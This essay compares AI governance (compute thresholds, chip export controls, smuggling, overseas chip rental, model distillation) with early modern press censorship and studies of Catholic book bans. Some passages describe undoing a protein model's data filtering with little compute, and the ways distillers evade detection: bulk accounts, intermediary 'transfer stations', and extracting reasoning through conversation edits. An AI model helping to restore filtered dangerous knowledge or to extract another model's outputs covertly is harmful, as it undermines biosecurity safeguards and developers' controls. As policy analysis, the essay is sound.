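| 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Restoring the filtered protein model of Maiwald and colleagues | About 17 hours |
| 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Training that model from scratch | Nearly 7 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | Threshold for biological models in a US order of 2023, since revoked | 9 years |
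| 10^24 FLOP | Highest amount allowed in one proposed treaty | 94 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the European Union's AI Act | 940 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in California's law | 9,400 years |

Restoring the protein model took about one five-hundred-thousandth of the computing power set as the European threshold. No threshold in force would cover it, and one low enough to do so would also cover anyone who ran a good gaming card for just over a week.

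### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

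The Commission also had to decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original. Maiwald and colleagues needed less than half of 1 per cent of the original compute to restore their largest protein model. A protein model is not a general-purpose model under these rules, but someone who restored dangerous knowledge to a language model with so little compute would also stay well under the threshold.

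In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the only American threshold designed for biology. State laws have partly replaced the order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including computing power used for later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a similar definition.

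None of these laws prevents anyone from training a large model. They are more like the rule that printers must notify the Company of a new press than the cap of twenty, so they protect the leading companies less than a cap would. If anything, the revenue test puts the extra work on those companies.

### Controlling where chips go

American export controls come closer to the English cap because they try to stop some people from getting the equipment at all. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and in practice refused them. The rules measure a chip's power mainly by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just below the limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later.

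The policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the government blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 the department began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the much more powerful H200. A Chinese company planning a data centre could reasonably have expected any of these policies to end within a year, so it had good reason to stockpile chips.

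Smugglers have also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in a single, well-connected cluster, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in two and a half days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so this exaggerates what any one buyer could do. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and whose workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

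Location verification is meant to make this harder. A trusted server sends a question to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can only delay the reply. A chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could not pass the test from Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away.

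The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers presumably would not install it. Nvidia has strongly opposed building remote shutdown into its chips, arguing that hackers could use it. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown features, so even a modest check may push buyers towards Chinese chips.

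Export rules also barely cover renting chips. A company in China can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip crossing the Chinese border. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not become final when Biden left office. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

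Cloud providers could make the smith's complaint with some justification. They know who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, but usually not what the chips are calculating. Many customers would leave a provider that inspected their work. Very large training runs are easier to recognise, because few other jobs keep thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks. A provider could reasonably report those runs without reading customers' data, but it couldn't recognise a 17-hour job on one chip this way.

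### A worldwide cap

The closest modern equivalent to the limit of twenty printers is a treaty proposed in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, place those above 10^22 under supervision, and bring any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cheat with an unmonitored cluster could not quickly reach the banned scale through computing power alone.

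Researchers proposed this treaty, and governments are not negotiating it. The United States and China would both have to accept inspectors and give up a technology that each hopes to lead. Even under this treaty, the restoration of a small biological model would go undetected, since sixteen H100s could do it in about an hour. The treaty would also restrict AI research, because its designers expect better methods to make a fixed limit on compute less and less useful.

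### Does compute measure danger?

The most serious objection to thresholds is that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover models as capable as those it once covered, while rising budgets brought more and more models above it.

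Developers have also shifted some computation from training to use. A model that uses more computation on each question, writing out and checking a long chain of reasoning, can do better than a larger model that answers immediately. The operator can also run thousands of copies at once. Laws that measure only training compute miss this later computation, so two models on the same side of a threshold can differ greatly in what they can do for someone with a large budget.

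Size is a particularly poor guide to the risk of specialised models. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this reason in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10^26 threshold, warning that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Sara Hooker argued more broadly against compute thresholds that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

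Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can work it out before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested. Regulators can use it to pick out the few models that deserve a close look, then use tests to decide what to require. If a threshold only triggers scrutiny, it is acceptable for it to include some harmless models, because the burden on their developers is mostly paperwork.

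This is a good answer for general-purpose models, where the largest runs have usually produced the broadest new abilities and regulators can adjust the threshold as methods improve. It does not answer Newsom's objection, because if only models from large runs are tested, a small biological model never will be. Evidence from protein models suggests that the safeguards on such models are the easiest to undo. For them, a rule based on the training data, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, makes more sense.

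### Who can make the machine

Any competent joiner and smith could make a wooden press. Randle Holme, a seventeenth-century writer on heraldry and the trades, listed joiners and smiths in *Printer; barber; felt-maker; hatter* among the craftsmen printers could not work without. Every sizeable English town had both. They mostly made furniture, tools and fittings, and the parts of a press looked nothing like one until they were assembled. An old press in a cellar was also nearly as good as a new one because, according to Plomer, printing as a trade did not change at all during the second half of the seventeenth century.

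Nobody can make an advanced AI chip in a cellar. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over these companies can limit supply without searching houses. Chips also lose their value within a few years as faster ones appear, so smugglers have to keep finding new ones. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs ten to fifteen megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide.

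Type was a better chokepoint than the press for similar reasons. London had only three notable foundries in the later seventeenth century, and the good type came from Holland. When the English founder Thomas James went there in 1710 to buy equipment, some Dutch founders would not sell to him at any price. One eventually sold him matrices, the moulds for casting letters, but not the steel punches used to make them. These refusals protected the Dutch trade for a while, but James came home with 3,500 matrices and set up the most important foundry in London.

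China is trying to do the same with chips on a much larger scale. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, already makes AI chips for the electronics company Huawei with older equipment, though in smaller numbers and to a lower standard than TSMC. Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but they have also given China a strong reason to build an industry that no foreign government can cut off. The chokepoint could be much weaker in ten years, so policies should not depend on it lasting.

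Limits on computing power are already weak against people who want to alter a model instead of building one. They need the published weights, some data and one chip for a night, and companies have sold millions of H100s. The Stationers could not keep track of a few dozen printing houses within walking distance of their hall. Stopping people from altering models by controlling hardware would mean tracking every chip, including those in universities, hospitals and small firms.

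## Foreign printing, smuggling and copying

Counting the presses in London did not stop printing in country houses or in Amsterdam. People who wanted to publish forbidden texts hid their equipment, printed abroad and smuggled the books in, or copied the texts by hand. Readers usually paid more for these copies. AI developers can get around restrictions in similar ways, by training in another country, starting from a foreign model or copying a stronger model's answers.

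### A press on a cart

The best-documented secret press in England printed the Marprelate tracts, which mocked the bishops under the invented name Martin Marprelate. Cummings counts seven tracts between October 1588 and September 1589. Much evidence survives because officials questioned so many people, and *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637* (Clayton, 2022) uses it to follow the press from house to house.

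John Penry, a minister, got the press from a Dutchman, and Robert Waldegrave, who had long printed illegal religious books, ran it. Waldegrave printed a thousand copies of the first tract in a manor house across the river from Hampton Court Palace. Within a month officials had questioned at least nine suspects. A farmer then carted the press to Fawsley Hall in Northamptonshire for fifty shillings, and Waldegrave worked there in a locked room, pretending to examine the owner's title deeds. The cart also carried two barrels of ink and twelve reams of paper, according to History Today's *The Hunt for Martin Marprelate*. Twelve reams is about 6,000 sheets, enough for a thousand copies of a 48-page pamphlet.

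The press moved again in January. After two more tracts, Waldegrave left, complaining about the working conditions, and his partners did not find another printer until mid-July. His replacement, John Hodgkins, took his team on a six-day journey to Lancashire, where a case of type fell off the cart and burst open in front of a crowd. The Earl of Derby's men soon caught the printers at work in Manchester. Penry and his friends still printed one last tract after that.

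A cobbler called Humphrey Newman took most of the copies to London, once passing off a pack of them as leather. He paid sixpence a copy and readers paid ninepence, so on one batch of 700 he stood to make £8 15s before expenses, more than one of Hodgkins's assistants earned in a year. Ninepence was a high price. In 1598 the Stationers' Company limited the price of ordinary new books to a penny for two sheets, so a 48-page pamphlet, which took six sheets, would have cost threepence.

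### False addresses

The title page of the first Marprelate tract jokingly gave its place of printing as "Oversea in Europe within two furlongs of a Bounsing Priest". Other printers gave false addresses that were meant to be believed. From about 1660, Dutch printers published French books under the name of Pierre Marteau of Cologne, a publisher who did not exist, and printers elsewhere kept using the name for generations.

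In England, the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* made printing under a false name an offence in itself. Printers had to put their own names on everything they printed. Those who did not could lose the books, and officials could wreck their press and type. A printer who forged the name or mark of someone with the sole right to a book also forfeited the copies.

These controls did not stop printers in Amsterdam. In 1767 Marc-Michel Rey printed *Le Militaire philosophe*, an attack on Christianity, there with London and the year 1768 on the title page. Bibliothèque Mazarine's *Historique problématique et méthode de l'Inventaire* notes new editions as late as 1776. The true origin of some illicit books is still uncertain. *'Very Knaves Besides'* (Reutcke, 2020) mentions a 1676 English translation of the Catholic mass, which the standard catalogue places in Antwerp and the state papers place in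 London.

English dissenters also relied on foreign printers. Clayton argues that in the early seventeenth century, writers, printers and political allies on both sides of the Channel built a lasting network, which he calls the "North Sea" underground.

### Over the mountains to Paris

France had a long land border and a large reading public, and publishers just across the border made a business of supplying the books French censors refused. The best known is the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), in a Swiss principality that belonged to the King of Prussia. Darnton (1971), in *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France*, uses letters from the people who moved the STN's books to reconstruct the route to Paris.

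Mule drivers carried the crates of books over the Jura mountains for 12 livres a quintal (100 pounds) and a stiff drink. Merchants on both sides of the border had already bribed the agents of the General Tax Farm, the private company that collected customs for the crown. Wagons took the crates to an inn outside Lyon, where a local bookseller got them past his own guild for another 5 livres a quintal. The crates then went to storerooms near Paris, such as one kept by a widow at Versailles, and pedlars smuggled the books into the city.

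A Lyon dealer named Revol told the STN that he and his partners had risked their freedom, lives, health, money and reputation for it. He said they had crossed flooded rivers and used weapons to make customs men return confiscated bales. Revol was defending his bill at the time, so he may have exaggerated.

Smuggling was still cheap per book. The mule driver and the Lyon guild together charged 17 livres a quintal, which added about three and a half sous (a sou was a twentieth of a livre) to a one-pound book, though bribes, wagons and pedlars added more. In 1771 the crown also gave foreign printers an advantage by taxing printing paper at home and letting it be exported duty-free. A ream then cost about 11 livres in Paris and 8 in Switzerland. If a ream weighed about 20 pounds, a Swiss printer saved 15 livres on the paper in a quintal of books, nearly enough to pay the mule driver and the guild.

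That September the crown tried to restore the balance by imposing a duty of 60 livres a quintal on imported books in French and Latin. This was more than three times what the driver and the guild charged, and it badly hurt provincial booksellers who had been openly exchanging stock with foreign firms.

Darnton did not try to estimate how many illegal books got through, and the STN may not have been typical. In *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, Burrows (2017) admits that when he began a database of the firm's trade, he too readily trusted earlier claims about how representative its archive was.

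### The packet nobody could open

Under England's Act of 1662, foreign books normally had to come in through London. A customs officer there could lose his post for releasing them before a scholar appointed by the bishops and a member of the Stationers' Company had seen the bales opened.

Four of the Commons' eighteen reasons against the Act, the fourth to the seventh, concerned this procedure. According to the journal on British History Online, members argued that other ports had as good a right to trade in books as London, and that the bishops had more important work than checking catalogues without pay. If the scholar or the Stationer did not turn up, the officer had to keep the books, so either the bishops or the Company could block any import by doing nothing. The Act also set no deadline, so an importer might be ruined while his stock lay in the customs house, and damp books might rot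 there.

Their seventh reason was that the rule was impossible to follow. An officer could not open a packet of books until both inspectors, a scholar and a Stationer, had arrived, but he could not know it held books until he opened it. He had to either send for them every time a packet came in or guess which packets held books. Newman's trick of passing books off as leather would have worked well on an officer who followed the Act strictly.

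Smugglers avoided these delays, which affected only importers who declared their books. Reutcke finds that Catholic books kept circulating in London under the Act, partly because its enforcers had other priorities and sometimes tolerated the trade.

### Copying by hand

Copying a text by hand required no press, type or shipping crates. Scholars have found some 2,000 surviving copies of about 250 clandestine philosophical texts from early modern Europe, many of them French. The most notorious was by Jean Meslier, a country priest who died leaving three copies of a 633-page manuscript in which he rejected everything he had preached.

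The copies went to royal officials, who should have been able to keep them secret. But curious people with the right connections got hold of the text and copied it, often only in part, according to a lecture from Université Paris Nanterre. The catalogue *Wealth & Welfare* reports that more than a hundred copies were soon in Paris, at ten louis each. A louis was worth 24 livres, so one copy cost 240 livres, about what a mule driver would have earned by carrying a ton of books over the Jura.

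*Clandestine Philosophical Literature in France* reports that the police usually thought it futile to arrest the writers of clandestine philosophical texts and tried to stop the copies spreading. The high price of the copies did much to limit their spread. Meslier reached a wider public only after Voltaire published extracts in 1762.

### Training on somebody else's chips

Renting chips in another country avoids the risks of smuggling them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) includes a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

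The Commerce Department moved to close this gap in its export rules in November 2026. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences where Chinese companies would get large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule has a reasonable chance of working against large customers, because data centre owners are much easier to find than mule drivers and want to keep buying American chips. It can do little about a customer who hides behind a series of shell companies, unless the data centre owner asks who is really paying.

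### Copying a model's answers

Distillation resembles hand copying because the copyist needs no access to the original equipment. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and records its answers and, when available, its step-by-step reasoning. The company then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers also distill their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap version of a large one.

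In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies believe this extraction greatly reduces the time and money needed to build a frontier model, and call it the core of the six companies' strategy.

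The evidence for that last claim is thinner. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it only for later models or revisions.

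China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral method that American companies use too. Some American critics agree. Masnick (2026), on Techdirt, compares it to reading and thinks "theft" is the wrong word, especially when it comes from companies that trained their own models on whatever text they could get.

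The US government has so far left most of the work of preventing distillation to the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither imposed a general policy on distillation nor put the accused companies on its Entity List, which restricts American business with them. Government agencies advised companies to share information, watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic no longer lets users edit a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

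Companies that try to detect distillation face much the same problem as the customs officer with an unopened packet. A question from a distiller may be identical to one from a student, so companies can detect distillation only from the pattern across thousands of requests. Spreading requests over enough accounts makes that pattern harder to see, and an honest customer who sends many requests may be mistaken for a distiller.

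Distillation threatens controls on computing power more than controls on data. It lets a developer with fewer chips catch up partly by training on the outputs of a model made by a developer with more. But if filtering has kept a subject out of the original model, distillation won't put it into the copy.

### The quarrel over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model capable enough to alarm Washington. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year's worth of policy debate into one news cycle. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered discouraging American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, including by limiting government purchases and warning about cybersecurity.

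Much of the American industry objected. Nvidia organised an open letter arguing that open weights stop the gains from AI concentrating in a few companies. OpenAI and Google signed it some days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it wanted would remove most of what makes open-weight models useful. He also thinks a ban would leave the rest of the world building its software on Chinese models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both had commercial reasons for their positions.

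Parliament's motives were just as mixed in 1662, when it banned English-language books printed abroad. It gave two reasons in the same sentence: to stop libels and to encourage printing as an English manufacture.

Masnick also doubted that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available for such a short time. But the September advisory states that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Either way, K3's weights were already public, and sanctions on Moonshot could not undo their release.

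A ban on foreign models would probably work on government departments and large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would do little about an individual with a copy on a private computer. The milder limits on government purchases affect only institutions that were already easy to supervise.

Restrictions on American models may also send users to foreign ones. In June, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any foreign person to access Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody. Kitson (2026) reports the argument that such measures help Chinese companies in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. Customers who had lost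 access could still download a Chinese open-weight model.

### Datasets that outlive their removal

Datasets are as hard to recall as model weights once they are public. Books3, a collection of about 196,000 books that a programmer posted in 2020, was commonly used to train language models. In August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group persuaded the site hosting it to take it down, but people could keep the files they already had, and copies still circulated. Anthropic downloaded pirated books to build its own library and, as Masnick points out, later paid authors a large settlement.

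Removing a dataset from its official home therefore mostly affects latecomers and people who obey the law. It does not change models already trained on the data, and a developer can distil those models without seeing the original files. This is a good reason to restrict dangerous biological data before publication, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, rather than try to withdraw it afterwards.

### When evasion defeats a control

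A smuggled book served its owner and perhaps a few friends. To reach more readers, somebody had to buy more paper, pay another carrier or spend weeks copying. A government that could not stop a book could still make it scarce and expensive. That was often enough for a government that feared rebellion, because a hundred rich Parisians with copies of Meslier would not start one.

Published weights take far less effort to spread than printed books. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 3 terabytes, which takes about seven hours to download on a fast connection. Running it is more expensive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs about 38 of them, which cost around $150 an hour at $4 each. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a company can, and it can then offer the model to everybody else. Smaller models cost much less to run.

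The number of users also matters less for some of the dangers that worry governments. A model that could really help to make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if only one determined group ran it, so making copies scarce is not enough. Controls on the data, the chips or the decision to publish have to work before the weights are public.

A control that only has to cause delay can succeed despite considerable evasion. People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told The Business Times in late November that Z.AI had not released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month as planned, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation. One of them said Z.AI had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from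 six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The sources are anonymous, and a company that is running late has a strong incentive to blame Washington. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that defend critical software, and each extra month before a rival releases a similar model gives them more time to find and repair weaknesses. A few months would help much less against a new virus, since developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes longer than that.

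## Effects beyond the forbidden material

Smugglers and copyists kept some forbidden books in circulation, but they could not help a Venetian publisher who had once printed a banned author and was now losing new writers to his competitors. Economists have recently begun to measure such side effects. Three teams have compared the lists of forbidden books, which the historian J. M. De Bujanda collected in a long series of volumes, with modern catalogues of what early printers and scholars produced. They found that Catholic censorship led printers to issue fewer books by the listed authors. They also found losses among publishers, writers and subjects that no list mentioned.

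### Forbidden authors after 1544

In the broadest study, Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 banned authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe between 1452 and 1650, and found that these authors had written 13.5 per cent of the editions.

Readers lose interest in most authors eventually, so Becker and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate that decline from the effect of a ban. They measured how much the printing of banned authors changed after a list appeared, compared it with the change for authors not on the list, and attributed only the difference to the ban. For each of nine lists, they looked at cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it, over the three decades before and after.

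Their best-known result is that after the University of Paris's list of 1544 appeared, the number of printed books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the number by other authors. That figure comes from a note in the introduction to both the 2021 and February 2023 versions of the paper. The main results in the 2023 version include a smaller figure for a different measure, a 23 per cent fall in the chance that a given author would be printed at all in a given city and decade. Both figures could be right if printers kept issuing some forbidden authors but brought out far fewer editions of each. But the 2023 results for numbers of editions vary more from list to list, so the 23 per cent figure is safer to rely on.

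Bans had larger effects inside the issuing authority's own territory than outside it. They also generally had larger effects in cities surrounded by many places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues used as a rough measure of local piety, so some printers may have obeyed because they agreed with the Church. The lists had less to change in Spain, where the Inquisition had been prosecuting people for decades over the kinds of books they banned and printers already issued very few of them. The team found no clear effect in Portugal.

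Authors listed only for particular books usually lost about as much as those whose entire works were forbidden. This partly reflects a limitation of the study, which counted everything by a listed author as forbidden because matching individual titles across so many editions was impractical. About a third of the listed authors were on the lists only for particular works, so some of the missing editions were of books that Catholics could lawfully print.

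For most of the lists, printers who had previously issued a banned author were 30 to 50 per cent less likely to print anything at all afterwards.

Becker and colleagues studied where notable people chose to live, using biographies of 32,156 people who were born or died in a European town between 1450 and 1650. Cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more of these people, especially academics, in the following decade. A city that doubled its output of forbidden books could expect only about 3 per cent more notable arrivals. This effect is hard to interpret because a tolerant city might attract both scholars and daring printers. The 2021 version of the paper also reported that cities printing more forbidden books grew faster, but the 2023 version omits that result. In a short magazine article, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) concluded that censorship had been "a mixed blessing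 for the Catholic Church", because it suppressed dissent but also drove away creative people.

### Twenty-seven Venetian publishers

For decades, Venice ignored Rome's requests to control its printers. That changed in 1547, when Henry VIII died and the emperor Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes. Venice had been friendly with both England and the princes, and now needed the pope's goodwill. Venice's own lists of banned books, from 1549 and 1554, never came into force, the first because publishers fought it. But Venice did enforce the Roman Index of 1559.

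Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, followed 27 family firms that published in Venice before 1540 and were still publishing there after 1575. They classed a firm as exposed if, between 1520 and 1547, it had published at least one book that a later list banned. Eighteen firms were exposed, although the banned titles made up only about 3.5 per cent of what they published. The 1547 cutoff was sensible because no publisher could have foreseen the change of policy and adjusted his catalogue in advance.

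Until 1559 output in the two groups followed similar trends, with the exposed firms publishing about 4.5 more books a year than the others. If the exposed firms had kept that lead, they would have averaged 13.5 books a year after 1559. They averaged about 7, a shortfall of 6.6 books, or 49 per cent. Banned books account for very little of this, since the shortfall was still 6.3 when Comino and colleagues left every banned title out of the count.

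The 49 per cent measures how far the exposed firms fell behind their rivals, which were growing. To separate the two changes, Comino and colleagues compared both groups with 20 publishers in German and Swiss cities where nobody enforced the Roman lists. By this comparison, the exposed Venetian firms lost about three books a year and the unexposed firms gained about three and a half, so the rivals' gain made up about half of the gap. These figures imply that the exposed firms' output fell by roughly 30 per cent, and that the 27 firms together published about a tenth less than they otherwise would have.

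Controls on content do not always protect the leading companies. In Venice, the three largest publishers in the decade before 1547 were Bindoni, Scoto and Nicolini, all of them exposed because they had published material that was later forbidden. They lost their position as a result, and by 1578 to 1587 the leaders were Giunta, Gardane and Rampazetto, none of them exposed. More new firms also entered the trade, about 7 a year after 1559 compared with 5.5 before. Most of the additional firms lasted less than three years, and many published Italian literature, perhaps taking risks that established firms no longer wanted.

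The exposed firms also cut back most on Italian literature, with a clear fall in poetry, plays and prose. Religious books made up 46 per cent of the banned titles these firms had published, but the fall in their religious publishing was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Comino and colleagues suggest that publishers found it easier to guess what the Church would call heresy than what it would call indecent.

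Exposed firms also became less likely to publish contemporary literary writers, but only those who were on no list. They were especially unlikely to publish the first Venetian book of a writer new to the city. This pattern was strongest for newcomers who had already published widely elsewhere and could presumably choose their publisher. That suggests publishers' caution may not be the only explanation, and that some authors avoided these firms because they did not want to be associated with a firm that had a bad reputation.

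The study's sample is small, with 27 firms, only nine of them unexposed. All had lasted until at least 1575, so the study describes how successful businesses adjusted. It also estimates that exposed firms closed about 38 years earlier than the others, but that estimate rests on the same few firms. The catalogue includes only editions of which a copy survives, and people were more likely to destroy banned books, but the result hardly changes when banned books are excluded.

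More puzzlingly, firms with many banned titles did no worse than firms with few. If bad reputation caused the losses, one banned author might have been enough. But the two groups could also have differed in some way the team did not measure. Comino and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of uncertainty about the next ban, or from the difficulty of moving into an unfamiliar kind of publishing.

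### Scholars who changed subject

Censorship can also affect what people choose to study. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, listed members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1749 and counted the editions of each scholar's work in today's library catalogues. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137 between the same periods.

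The scholars whom the Church censored had published far more than other scholars, but the gap narrowed over time. Blasutto and de la Croix think that able people learned to keep to safe subjects. They mention Michelangelo Ricci, a competent Roman mathematician who left mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. One career proves little, and there is no record of the books that people decided not to write, so they estimated the loss with a mathematical model of how knowledge passes from one generation to the next.

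In the model, every book is either compliant with Church teaching or revolutionary. Each generation learns from the books it can find and then writes new ones. Every author brings a printer one project of each kind, and the printer publishes whichever is worth more. A censor removes a fraction of the revolutionary books, written β. The next generation has fewer of them to learn from, so its own revolutionary work is weaker and printers choose more of the safe kind. The process feeds on itself, and the direction depends on whether the share of revolutionary books is above or below a tipping point:

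tipping point = 1 / (2 − β)

Without censorship, revolutionary work tends to grow once its share passes a tipping point of 50 per cent. Blasutto and de la Croix estimated that the Church removed 18 per cent of revolutionary books, which raises the tipping point to about 55 per cent. They estimated Italy's starting share, for 1470 to 1539, at 52 per cent. That share would have slowly risen to 62 per cent by 1680 to 1749 without censorship, but it fell to 29 per cent with it.

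They conclude that without censorship the average natural log of publications per scholar would have been 6.0 in the last period, 43 per cent higher than the 4.2 in the model with censorship. In publications, that is about 400 instead of 67 for a typical scholar, or six times as many. They attribute about half of the loss to people moving into compliant subjects and the other half to the missing books themselves. By the same method, Italy's economic decline had a much smaller effect. If income per head had not fallen, the average log would have been about 12 per cent higher.

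A sixfold difference is hard to believe, and it depends on Italy starting in the narrow gap between the two tipping points. If the true share had been 48 per cent, revolutionary work would have declined even without censorship from Rome. The model also allows almost no improvement in compliant knowledge, so it may overstate the harm of moving into safe subjects. In its favour, the model roughly reproduced Britain's rise when run without censorship and from a lower starting point. Other versions of the calculation gave gains of 27 to 59 per cent. The direction of the result is credible, since Italy did fall behind and its best scholars did publish less, but its size is much less certain.

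The model also leaves out most of what people usually mean by self-censorship. Talent moves because forbidden books have become scarce, not because anyone is afraid, and Comino and colleagues added fear only as an extra check. There is some evidence of fear from Venice, where the historian Paul Grendler, whom they quote, found that by 1560 writers had become "noticeably more cautious" and that a generation of authors who mocked the clergy had died or retired.

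### How the forbidden categories widened

Writers had reason to be cautious because the list of dangerous subjects kept growing. Leo X's condemnation of Luther in 1520 targeted Protestant theology. The Roman Index of 1559 included Boccaccio and Machiavelli, and according to Comino and colleagues it was the first to extend to books on subjects other than religion. The rules of 1564 banned obscene books without defining obscenity. With the Index of 1596, Rome tried to let local clergy ban unlisted books they considered immoral, and backed down only after Venice's printers objected. Horatio Brown, a nineteenth-century historian of Venetian printing, complained that Rome had condemned an immense number of books over trivialities, sometimes a single word.

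Censorship reached science after literature. Blasutto and de la Croix describe how Pope Clement VII learned of Copernicus's ideas in 1533 and liked them, yet by 1616 Rome considered them heretical. The Church also censored supporters of atomism, the theory that matter consists of tiny indivisible particles, because it contradicted Aristotle. Jesuits fought the related mathematical idea that a line consists of infinitely small parts. The historian Amir Alexander argues that if the Jesuits had won, there would have been no calculus. Judith Grabiner, reviewing his book, replied that seventeenth-century mathematics had too many successes for philosophical objections to stop it, and Blasutto and de la Croix also think Alexander claims too much.

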